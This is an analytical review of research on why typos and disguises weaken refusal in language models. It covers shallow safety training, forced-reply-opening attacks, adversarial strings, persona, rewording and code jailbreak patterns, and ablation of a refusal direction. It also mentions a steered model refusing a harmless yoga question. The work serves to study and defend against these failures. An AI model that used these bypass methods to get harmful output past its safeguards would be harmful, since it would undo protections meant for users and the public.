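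These figures probably overstate the filter's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers seem to have chosen the thresholds and measured accuracy on the same prompts. About five-sixths of those prompts were also encoded, whereas very few of the prompts a real service receives are. At 99.8 percent accuracy, the filter would have made about 240 errors on the test collection. If all of them were false alarms, it would have flagged 1.2 percent of the ordinary prompts.

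The filter also has trouble with languages such as Chinese and Arabic, where even normal text can have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan propose using GPT-2's tokenizer to recognise such scripts first, but they leave open how to detect encoded text within them. When only part of a prompt is encoded, the average number of characters per token may look normal, so they check a short window of tokens at a time.

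They did not test ordinary typos, and a single typo would probably go undetected. "Dr Smith is a doctor" has 20 characters and, if each word is one token, 5 tokens, or 4.0 characters per token. If the typo "doctro" splits into two tokens, the ratio falls to 3.3, still well above the GPT-4o threshold of 2.92. Raising the threshold enough to catch it would also flag ordinary prompts that contain unusual names or technical terms.

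The filter's success is weak evidence about why refusal fails. It confirms that encoded text produces different tokens, but a model might comply with it for some other reason. The filter also detects unusual text whether or not it is harmful, so a service that blocked everything it flagged would also block harmless puzzles and encoded data.

### What byte-level models could show

A byte-level model reads text one byte at a time, and in English each letter is one byte. It therefore reads "doctor" and "doctro" as the same six units with the last two swapped. If misspellings weaken refusal by breaking up tokens, they should weaken it less in a byte-level model with the same safety training.

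Byte-level models read some noisy text better. Among the 14 models Altıntaş and colleagues compared, the one that read bytes lost 4 percent of its accuracy on English spelling errors, while the average loss was 11 percent. But on other English noise, which included random typos, look-alike letters and scanning errors, it lost 14 percent, barely less than the average of 15. The model with a tokenizer called Comma, which uses longer tokens, lost 5 percent on the spelling errors and 11 percent on the other noise. So a model can be this robust without reading bytes, at least among base models of about a billion parameters answering easy questions.

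The advantage of byte-level models also appears in other comparisons. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) tested 7-billion-parameter models on programming problems. Altering the prompts reduced the success rate of a model with a tokenizer from 32.9 to 14.9 percent, and that of a byte-level model from 26.2 to 18.7 percent. However, the largest differences came from changes to formatting, such as spaces and indentation, which are a different problem from misspelled words.

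*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) describes a model that reads the characters of each word and then combines them into one vector per word. This model lost less accuracy than one with an ordinary tokenizer when the researchers scrambled, replaced or deleted a tenth of the characters in each word. When they put the prompt in capitals, the ordinary model lost three times as much accuracy as the hierarchical one.

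All these experiments measure understanding. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether byte-level models also keep their refusals better.

Such a test now looks feasible. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model into a byte-level model, using less than 1 percent of a typical pretraining budget. They then improved its instruction following without further training, by subtracting the base model's weights from those of an instruction-tuned Olmo 3 and adding the difference to the matching layers of Bolmo. Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1 to 67.4 percent, about the same as the instruction-tuned Olmo 3's 66.9 percent.

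The same procedure might transfer safety training. The version of Olmo 3 in that experiment was trained only to follow instructions, so researchers would need to use the finished chat model, which was also trained on safety examples. They would first have to confirm that the transfer worked on clean requests, because Minixhofer and colleagues found that this kind of merging usually, but not always, succeeds. They could then give both models the same misspelled requests, harmful and harmless, and compare how much refusal and understanding each one lost.

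If misspelling weakened refusal in Olmo 3 but much less in Bolmo, broken tokens would be the likely cause. Equal losses would be harder to interpret, because Bolmo still relies partly on Olmo 3's tokenization. It groups bytes into patches before its main layers process them, and it learned to place the boundaries where Olmo 3's tokenizer would. It also adds the vector of the longest Olmo 3 token ending at each byte to that byte's own vector. The typo in "doctro" could therefore disturb Bolmo's patches much as it disturbs Olmo 3's tokens. A model that processed every byte separately would give a clearer answer, but it would need its own safety training.

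## Is safety training too shallow to survive noise?

Whether noise acts through letters or tokens, it often leaves a request readable, and it isn't obvious why refusal in particular should fail. One proposed explanation is that safety training is shallow. Researchers use "shallow" to mean either that the training makes only a small change to the model as a whole or that it mainly changes the first few words of a reply. Training could be shallow in one sense but not the other.

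### A small change to the model

A very small change can be enough to teach refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) *BA*.

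Here *α* sets the strength of the change, and the rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*. With a rank of 1, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires learning 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million. Rank-1 changes made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved more of their reasoning ability.

Ordinary training doesn't necessarily make such a small change. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned all the weights of the 14-billion-parameter model, the change had a stable rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers. (Stable rank estimates how many independent directions a change effectively uses.)

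Refusal may still depend on only a few parts of the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites earlier findings that about 50 attention heads mediate refusal in Llama models, and that 5 percent of neurons can account for over 90 percent of the causal effect on safety. *LoX* (2025) proposes that later fine-tuning makes models less safe by counteracting the few strongest directions of the change made by safety training.

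Noise in a request doesn't change the weights, so a small weight change from safety training need not be fragile. But LoRA's arithmetic suggests how noise could weaken its effect. For an input vector **x**, a rank-1 change adds the fixed direction *B*, scaled by how far **x** lies along *A*. If a misspelling halved that scaling factor, it would halve what safety training contributes at that point, though other layers might make up the loss. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested only plain harmful requests, so their results don't show whether this happens.

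### A change to the first few words

The other meaning of "shallow" comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained models with their base versions, one reply token at a time. Let *P*ₖ(*v*) be the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token *v* at position *k*, and let *Q*ₖ(*v*) be the base model's probability. Both models see the same request and the same reply up to that point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at position *k* is

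*D*ₖ = Σ *P*ₖ(*v*) log(*P*ₖ(*v*) / *Q*ₖ(*v*)),

summed over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that doesn't. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal token 99 percent and the base model gives it 10 percent, the divergence is about 2.2. If the two models give some later token 60 and 58 percent, it is less than 0.001.

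Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured how far the safety-trained model's predictions diverged from the base model's at each token of the answer. In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the safety-trained model's predictions were much like the base model's.

The opening words have so much influence because a base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. When Qi and colleagues made base models begin their replies with a refusal, the share of harmful replies fell steeply.

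| Opening given to the base model | Harmful replies, Llama 2 7B | Harmful replies, Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These models had no safety training, but they had learned in pretraining that people who write that they cannot do something rarely go on to do it. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to begin its response with a refusal.

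### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow because models get little practice in recovering once they have begun a harmful reply. People who write example refusals don't start to help and then change their minds. When training instead rewards or penalises replies that the model generates itself, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from.

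*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Supervised fine-tuning raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 10 percent, this factor is 0.9. If it gives a later word 95 percent, because the sentence is by then plainly a refusal, the factor is only 0.05. Lyu, Cai and colleagues prove that when later tokens are nearly certain, they provide almost no learning signal.

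Real replies only partly meet that condition. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions, but Lyu and colleagues describe levels around 0.5, not close to 1. At 0.5 the push is still substantial, so the proof explains a tendency for learning to weaken later in the reply, not a complete halt. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason for this tendency. Every later prediction depends on the early tokens, so the parameters that handle them receive learning signals from many parts of the reply.

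### Teaching a model to recover

If safety training covers only the opening of a reply, developers can also train a model to refuse partway through. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which the reply to a harmful request starts to help, breaks off and refuses. If the request were a harmless question about cakes, such a reply might read "First, heat the oven to. I can't help with that." Half of the time the reply was an ordinary refusal, and otherwise the harmful start was between 1 and 100 tokens long. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on these examples, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness.

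| Test | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Disruptive string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, which confirms that the training had more effect on later parts of the reply. The model's general helpfulness fell slightly, with its win rate against a fixed comparison model dropping from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

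The last test is the closest to input noise because it changes the request, and it shows the smallest improvement. On another set of requests, the same kind of string produced harmful replies in 65.6 percent of cases before the training and 19.0 percent after. However, a string that a program chose to defeat refusal is very different from a typing error, and the experiment included no misspelled requests.

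Qi and colleagues also tried protecting the opening of the reply instead of extending safety beyond it. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on harmless data to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. When they kept the model's predictions for the first five reply tokens close to their original values, the rate rose only to 3.2 percent, and the summaries were almost as good. This supports the claim that much of the model's safety depended on those tokens.

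Later training methods affect tokens further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely a safety-trained model is than an unaligned one to produce each token of an unsafe reply. At positions 20 to 100, the average difference in log-probability was 3.3 with the comparison training and 9.0 with a staged form of training. If these are natural logarithms, the tokens were about 27 times and 8,100 times less likely, respectively. The comparison training was therefore not purely shallow, since it also made unsafe tokens much less likely well past the opening.

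### A thin margin

If a refusal depends on its opening words, noise could easily upset it when the model only narrowly prefers those words. The first token often shows whether a model will refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that "I" opens the large majority of refusals by Llama 3.1 8B and almost none of its compliant answers, which most often open with "The" or "To". *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly a model favors refusal by dividing the total probability of words that typically open a refusal by the total for words that typically open a compliant answer, then taking the logarithm. If those were the only possible openings, the result would be the log-odds of refusal, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of refusal.

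Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model opens with a refusal 99 percent of the time. The log-odds of refusal are then log(0.99 / 0.01), or about 4.6. If noise lowers them by 4.2, they fall to 0.4, and the probability of refusal drops to 1 / (1 + *e*⁻⁰·⁴), or about 60 percent. This result depends heavily on the model's initial refusal rate.

| Probability of refusal on clean text | After a fall of 1 in log-odds | After a fall of 4.2 |
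|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 12% |
| 99% | 97% | 60% |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.3% |

Models in the last two rows could look equally safe in a test of 100 clean requests, but under the same noise, one would refuse almost all of them and the other little more than half.

Noise affects understanding less than refusal because understanding draws on evidence from many tokens. Suppose that ten words in a request each add 2 to the log-odds that it is about baking, for a total of 20. If typos make four of the words useless, the remaining 12 still put the probability above 99.999 percent. Understanding is almost unharmed by this loss of 8, which is larger than the loss of 4.2 that ruined the refusal.

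This contrast is slightly oversimplified. A model also computes its first reply token from the whole request, so the decision to refuse may combine evidence from all of it too. The difference is that the model has to decide right at the start of its reply, and then tends to continue as it began.

The KL result shows that safety training changed the opening of the response more than the rest, but it doesn't show that the margin is thin. The opening would also have changed most if training had made refusal there almost certain. To find the size of the margin, researchers would have to measure the log-odds of refusal at the first token on clean and misspelled versions of the same requests.

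*Latent Undertow* provides rough behavioural evidence by comparing three small models' replies to clean and misspelled versions of harmful requests. Typos changed whether the model refused in 27 of 294 pairs. In 15 the model moved towards compliance, mostly when every second word had a typo, and in 12 it moved towards refusal. This is consistent with some requests lying near the threshold for refusal, where noise can push them either way. The two counts are too close to show that typos weaken refusal on average.

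### What happens after a wrong start

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined the internals of models that had failed to refuse. Kwon forced the opening of the answer and then let the model continue, which cut refusal of harmful requests from 100 to 3 percent in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Three other small models behaved similarly.

Kwon had trained a probe to read harm from the vector at the last token of the request, on a scale from 0 to 1. The requests that the models now complied with still scored between 0.91 and 0.98, about as high as the ones they normally refused. These scores show how strongly the models registered harm, but not that the signal had survived an attempt to disrupt it, because a model processes the request before the reply and nothing in the reply can alter the vector that the probe reads. A typo in the request can alter that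 vector, and Kwon notes that changes to the prompt may weaken the signal, so we can't assume the result holds for noise.

Kwon also tested where in the reply the harm signal matters, by restoring it at different positions across the forced opening and the next 18 tokens. Restoring it over the first half of that stretch brought refusal back to 42 percent, about the same as the 41 percent from restoring it over the whole stretch. Refusal reached only 6 percent when the signal was restored over the second half, even at double strength, and 9 percent when it was restored only at the position where the model's own words begin. The effect therefore depends on the early part of the reply, and restoring the signal at a single token is not enough.

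Kwon also tested why the forced opening affects the reply so strongly. In a base model with no safety training, blocking attention from the early reply to the forced opening cut harmful content from 64 to 25 percent, while blocking the same amount of attention to other text left it at 64 percent. Since a base model has no trained refusal for the opening to suppress, much of the effect must come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began, which is also the tendency in Lyu and colleagues' proof.

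Most of these measurements come from models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The forced opening was less effective on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which still refused in about a quarter of its replies. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar interference produced many harmful replies from some leading commercial models and hardly any from others. That comparison is uneven because not every service lets a user dictate the start of a reply.

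### Shallowness does not explain the wrong start

All of these experiments begin by steering the model away from refusal. Noise in a request doesn't do that directly, because the model still generates its own first word. If it starts to comply, something must have made refusal less likely. Shallow training explains why the model doesn't recover afterwards, but not why a misspelling should make it start complying.

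The chance of a harmful reply is roughly the chance of a wrong start multiplied by the chance of failing to recover from it. For the second chance, we can use the rates Qi and colleagues found with five supplied tokens, which were 42.1 percent before the recovery training and 2.8 percent after it. If noise raised the chance of a wrong start from 1 to 10 percent, for example, the rate of harmful replies would rise from 0.42 to 4.2 percent in the original model and from 0.03 to 0.28 percent in the retrained one. Retraining would make harmful replies about 15 times rarer, but noise would still multiply them by ten in both models.

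If recovery training reduced harmful replies to misspelled requests, we would still know little about why refusal had failed. The model might be recovering from wrong starts, whatever caused them. Or the ordinary refusals that made up half of the training examples may have widened the margin in favor of refusal at the first token. Training a second model on ordinary refusals alone would separate these effects.

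Shallow training also seems more widespread than the asymmetry. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as a known feature of current models in general, yet misspelling clearly raised compliance in only two of the eight models in *SORRY-Bench*. Shallowness may be one condition for the asymmetry, but something else has to weaken the first step. Broken tokens, a weaker internal signal of harm, or safety data with too few misspellings could do so.

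Longer refusals may not be enough even for recovery. Lyu and colleagues found that a reply that begins as a refusal can still turn harmful if something disturbs it later, and they argue that a model has to learn to return to refusal from any point. Models may already have what they need to do this, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal recognition of harm persists while it writes.

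### Does reasoning give a second chance?

A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers, so its final decision to refuse or comply could depend on more than its opening words.

Li and colleagues tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. Some can answer with reasoning on or off, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives the share of unsafe replies to *SORRY-Bench* requests, which in this study included many rewritten and disguised versions.

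| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, answer only | Reasoning on, thoughts or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8.79% | 11.48% | 15.63% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.03% | 13.30% | 21.88% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 6.47% | 9.25% | 15.43% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.92% | 9.12% | 12.31% |
| Average | 9.30% | 10.79% | 16.31% |

Li and colleagues count a reply as unsafe if either the thoughts or the answer contain harmful material. By this measure, reasoning raised the average share of unsafe replies from 9.30 to 16.31 percent. Most of the increase came from the thoughts, which the automatic judge sometimes marked as unsafe just because they discussed a harmful topic before a refusal. When only the answers were judged, reasoning made the three Qwen3 models less safe and GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, safer.

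Reasoning did better when the researchers forced the opening of the reply, helping most models on most sets of requests. On one set, 35.2 percent of replies from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B were unsafe with reasoning off, and none were with it on. So reasoning seems to help a model recover from a wrong start, but it doesn't reliably make the model more likely to start well. A model facing noisy input needs to do both, and it also needs to read the request correctly. GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typos with reasoning set to high than with it off.

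How a model's reasoning begins also matters. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 with instruction-tuned models from the same families. The two kinds of model had fairly similar internal signals of refusal while reading a harmful request, but in the reasoning models the signal dropped sharply at the first token of the reply. These models nearly always began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse.

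Starting the thoughts with the word "Safety" cut harmful replies from 37.38 to 4.47 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.20 to 20.13 percent in the 7-billion-parameter one. Longer openings were not consistently better. The drop in the signal can't be the whole cause, because it was smaller in the less safe model. On Yang and colleagues' relative measure, the drop was 20 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 189 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one.

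Yang and colleagues then trained an artificial token to replace that first word. It reduced harmful replies further, to 2.2 and 4.8 percent, but in the smaller model it raised a measure of wrong decisions about borderline requests from 13.2 to 37.2 percent. It was also less effective against prompts designed to defeat refusal. They suggest that such prompts act earlier, by changing how the model judges the request. Noise might do the same, in which case the model would misjudge the request before a better opening could help.

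For some requests, refusal becomes likely or unlikely later, during the reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and generated ten new endings from that point to see when refusal became likely. It used requests for which different lines of reasoning had led to different outcomes, so it doesn't show how common such requests are.

Training can make the reasoning more dependable. Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models either on plain example replies or on examples that reason about safety first, then tested them on harmful requests in seven forms, including role play and text with the vowels removed. Reasoning examples lowered the share of harmful replies from 34.3 to 6.7 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 31.0 to 7.9 percent in Gemma 2 9B. They also reduced mistaken refusals of harmless requests in all three models. On a larger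 set of adversarial prompts, the share of harmful replies fell much less, from 47.8 to 45.3 percent in Llama and from 44.2 to 38.6 percent in Gemma, and Qwen3 8B did not improve.

Two recent methods extend such training beyond the opening in different ways. *SAVeR²* (2026) rewards safe reasoning and reports a high divergence from the base model throughout replies to harmful requests, with little change on general ones. *ShallowDefend* has the model assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The divergence between the models before and after safety training spreads across this assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. Overwriting the decision changed the safety of the reply in both directions, so safety still depends heavily on one decision, even though the model has more time to think before making it.

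## Where inside the model is refusal decided?

The last of the four explanations holds only if recognizing harm and refusing are separate inside the model. To test this, researchers first have to find a signal for each in the residual stream, usually a direction computed by comparing two averages.

### A direction from two averages

Researchers run the model on a set *H* of harmful requests and a set *N* of harmless ones, and record the residual stream at the same layer and token position each time. If **x**(*p*) is the vector for request *p*, the difference-of-means direction is

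**r** = (1/|*H*|) Σ **x**(*p*) over *H* − (1/|*N*|) Σ **x**(*p*) over *N*,

where |*H*| and |*N*| are the numbers of requests in the two sets.

In a simplified example, the residual stream has only two numbers. Three harmful requests give (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), which average (5, 2). Three harmless ones give (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), which average (1, 2). The difference, **r**, is (4, 0). The second number varies from request to request, perhaps with length, but it cancels out because its average is the same in both sets. Adding **r** to the harmless request at (1, 2) moves it to (5, 2), the harmful average. Removing the direction sets the first number to zero, so (5, 2) and (1, 2) both become (0, 2), and later layers receive the same input for both requests.

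The method picks up anything that differs on average between the sets. If the harmful requests had also been longer, with an average of (5, 4), the direction would have been (4, 2), a mixture of harm and length. A harder problem is that a safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. The two sets therefore differ in both harm and refusal, and we can't tell from the averages which the direction represents.

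### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 requests of each kind and measured at the template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's message and the model's reply. Each pairing of a layer and a template token gave a candidate direction, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests without much effect on the model's other behaviour.

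The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction largely stopped the refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the removal experiment and found that refusal of harmful requests fell from 68 to 20 percent, while refusal of harmless requests stayed at zero. One direction therefore controlled most, but not all, of the model's refusal in that test.

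The model may have given the yoga reply because the added vector made it treat yoga as dangerous, or because the vector only pushed it towards refusing and it then produced a reason to fit. The direction came from sets that differed in both harm and refusal, so these experiments don't show which explanation is right.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harm from refusal by measuring at both the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token, which ends the prompt. The model has access to the full request at both positions, so any difference between them must come from how it processes the request. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that a model could stop refusing a harmful request when the closing template tokens were missing, which suggested that refusal forms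 at those tokens.

They also needed requests where the model's response didn't match the harmfulness of the request, so they collected harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. All of these were plain requests with no tricks in the wording. At each layer, they compared them with two reference groups, the harmful requests that the model had refused and the harmless ones that it had accepted.

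| Request | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

At the end of the instruction, requests grouped by whether they were harmful, and at the end of the template they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse them. The pattern held in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2. The researchers also checked the other template tokens and three tokens before them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the last instruction token was the only position where both the harmful requests the models accepted and the harmless ones they refused grouped by harm in all the models.

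The researchers acknowledged that their reading could be wrong because the model might misclassify the unusual cases. If the model accepted a harmful request because it misclassified the request as harmless, the vectors at the template token could be grouped by perceived harm and still match the model's behaviour. For this to explain the whole table, the model would have to classify the request correctly at the end of the instruction and then reclassify it a few tokens later. That seems less natural than two separate signals, but the grouping alone can't rule it out.

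### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token, then added each to the model's activations as it processed harmless requests. Adding either direction made the model refuse. We would expect this if recognising harm normally leads to refusal, but it doesn't show that the two directions do different things.

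In the reply-inversion test, the prompt describes what a user wants, for example to make a cake, and asks whether the request could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A model that recognises harm therefore has to use a word that usually opens a helpful reply, while one that judges the request harmless has to use a word that sounds like a refusal. The table gives the typical answers that Zhao and colleagues describe.

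| Request | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (when added) | "No" |
| A harmful request | "Certainly" | "No" (when subtracted) | "No" |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm both ways. For the refusal direction, the harmful request is more informative than the cake request, where the model would have kept answering "No" even if adding the direction had done nothing. If the refusal direction had made requests seem more harmful, the answer for the harmful request should have stayed "Certainly". Instead it changed to "No", denying that the request could cause harm. The direction seems to have pushed the model towards a negative word whatever the question was.

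On the forum LessWrong, a reader called jamies questioned what "refusal" meant in this experiment. It counted the answer "No", whereas the earlier experiments counted stock phrases such as "Sorry". A model that says "No" has answered the question, not refused to answer it. The reader thought this might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal, but accepted that the test still showed a difference between the two directions.

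The researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" answers, and said that the direction's name mainly describes its function. They thought it elicits words that express refusal, and that the context determines which ones. Without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", they expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer something like "No".

The objection doesn't affect the evidence for a separate harmfulness direction, but it suggests that the refusal direction may only push the model towards words it learned to use when declining. This fits the evidence that safety training mostly changes the opening words of a reply. If so, a decision to decline could involve more than this direction.

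### How separate are the two signals?

In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1. This shows that the two directions differ, but a low cosine is weak evidence by itself because unrelated features are nearly perpendicular by default in a high-dimensional space. Two random directions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 2 7B typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, so a value of 0.1 also hints at a slight connection.

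Other researchers measured a similar cosine, 0.16, in OpenAI's GPT-OSS (*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, 2026). Harmful and harmless requests were clearly separated along the harm direction in that model, with averages about five standard deviations apart. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that the harm signal also remained easier to separate than the refusal signal over conversations of several turns.

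Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal also hardly changed when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. They used the signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the group its internal vector falls into. The detector was 75 percent accurate with Qwen2 on requests that used persuasion, versus 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. Qwen2 therefore had the information needed to identify these requests, even though it could still be persuaded to comply.

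### From layer to layer

Token position is only half of the location, and the other half is the layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tracked the harm signal at the last token of the prompt through every layer of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They computed a separate direction for each layer,

**v** ∝ **S**⁻¹(**μ**ₕ − **μ**ₛ),

where **μ**ₕ and **μ**ₛ are the average vectors for harmful and safe requests, and **S** measures how much requests of the same kind differ from one another. Dividing by this variation gives less weight to features, such as length or style, that vary widely within each group.

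In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the cosine between the request's vector and this direction stayed near zero up to about layer 8. It then rose steadily for harmful requests, reaching 0.4 or more in the late layers, but showed no consistent trend for harmless ones. The rise began at different depths for different kinds of harm. On average, the signal crossed a fixed threshold at layer 14 for direct harmful requests and at layer 19 for social stereotypes.

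The jailbreak signal crossed at about layer 7, which is surprisingly early for prompts designed to hide their intent. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the signal's shape to such prompts revealing their purpose gradually. However, that describes the order of the words, and the last token has access to all of them from the first layer. Perhaps jailbreaks have a recognisable style that the model registers early.

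The researchers also removed the harm direction at a single layer and counted refusals of 200 jailbreak prompts that the models would normally refuse.

| Where they removed the harm direction | Refusals, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals, OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| An early layer | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| The layer where the signal rose fastest | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| A late layer | 88.0% | 86.5% |

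Removing the "harm" direction in an early layer probably did little because the signal had hardly formed and later layers could still build it. Removing it in a late layer may have done little because the signal had already had its effect. The middle layers therefore seem to matter most for turning recognition of harm into refusal. This reading is uncertain because the models still refused about 60 percent of the prompts even in the most effective case, and because the last token of the prompt may be a template token, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal. The "harm" direction could therefore contain both harm and refusal signals.

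The timing of the harm signal could matter for misspelled words. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B recovered these words best around layer 15 of 32. If Llama 3.1 8B is similar, its harm signal starts to build before the model has finished recovering the words that the signal depends on.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar sequence in a multilingual model. A probe could identify the language of the text with 99.6 percent accuracy in layer 1, 40 percent in layer 11 and 96 percent by layer 18. The model detected harm in the middle layers, where its vectors depended least on the language. The change that accompanied refusal was small there and grew about sixfold between layers 11 and 18. At every layer, this change was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction. This could explain how a model can recognise harm about equally well in several languages but refuse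 more reliably in some.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) proposes a finer division inside each layer, in which attention recognises harm and the feed-forward block (MLP) produces the refusal. The paper measures how much information about harm each part adds to the residual stream, and how much that addition changes the evidence for refusal.

### Three ways for the signals to fail

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to both signals when a model complies with a disguised harmful request. They first compared the two signals' directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine similarity between the directions peaked around layer 12 and fell from roughly layer 20 to layer 28. The signals are therefore closely linked in the middle layers of this model and separate in the late layers, where a request can activate one without the other.

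Qwen2.5 7B had no such peak in its middle layers. The cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, so not every model has a stage where harm and refusal share a direction.

Chua and colleagues then examined three kinds of successful jailbreaks. Each kind produced a different pattern in layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B before the model began its response.

| Disguise | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
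|---|---|---|
| A persona for the model to adopt | Active | Suppressed |
| A reworded request | Suppressed | Active |
| A request presented as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The fourth explanation predicts that noise produces the first pattern, in which the model detects harm but doesn't refuse. In the third pattern, the model processes the request much like a harmless one, so it fails to detect the harm.

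The second pattern, in which the model complied with requests even though the refusal signal was active, is the hardest to explain. If the refusal direction alone decided whether the model refused, it should have refused these requests. Either the signal was too weak to take effect or something else overrode it. Chua and colleagues nevertheless summarise their results as showing that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, which doesn't fit this pattern. The differences were also less clear in Qwen2.5 7B, where the persona and rewording prompts activated both signals to some degree.

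### Recognition that returns during the reply

The researchers repeated the analysis on the model's replies, using the average vector over the first 32 tokens. To find a harm direction, they compared harmful continuations with harmless ones. To find a refusal direction, they compared refusals with harmful continuations of the same requests, so that the topic would not differ.

During the reply, both signals were moderate for the code prompts and strong for the persona and rewording prompts, about as strong as in ordinary harmful continuations. A model can thus miss the harm in a request but detect it in the answer it is writing. By then it has started to comply, and it usually continues, as in the experiments on forced openings.

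This could be important for noisy requests. A model usually replies in correctly spelled words with familiar tokens, so it may recognise harm in its answer even if misspellings in the request hid it. Chua and colleagues did not test this.

They found the same broad structure in Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B. In all five model families, the harm and refusal signals were distinct during the reply, and each was related to its counterpart in the prompt. In the prompt, the two signals separated most clearly in Llama and Gemma.

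### Training the signals to act together

If models fail because harm registers without triggering refusal, training that strengthens the link should help. Chua and colleagues designed a method for this, which they call harmfulness-and-refusal coupling. For a harmful request, let *a* be the cosine between the vector at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and let *b* be the cosine between the vector at the template token and the refusal direction. The training penalty is

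max(0, *m* − *a*) + max(0, *m* − *b*),

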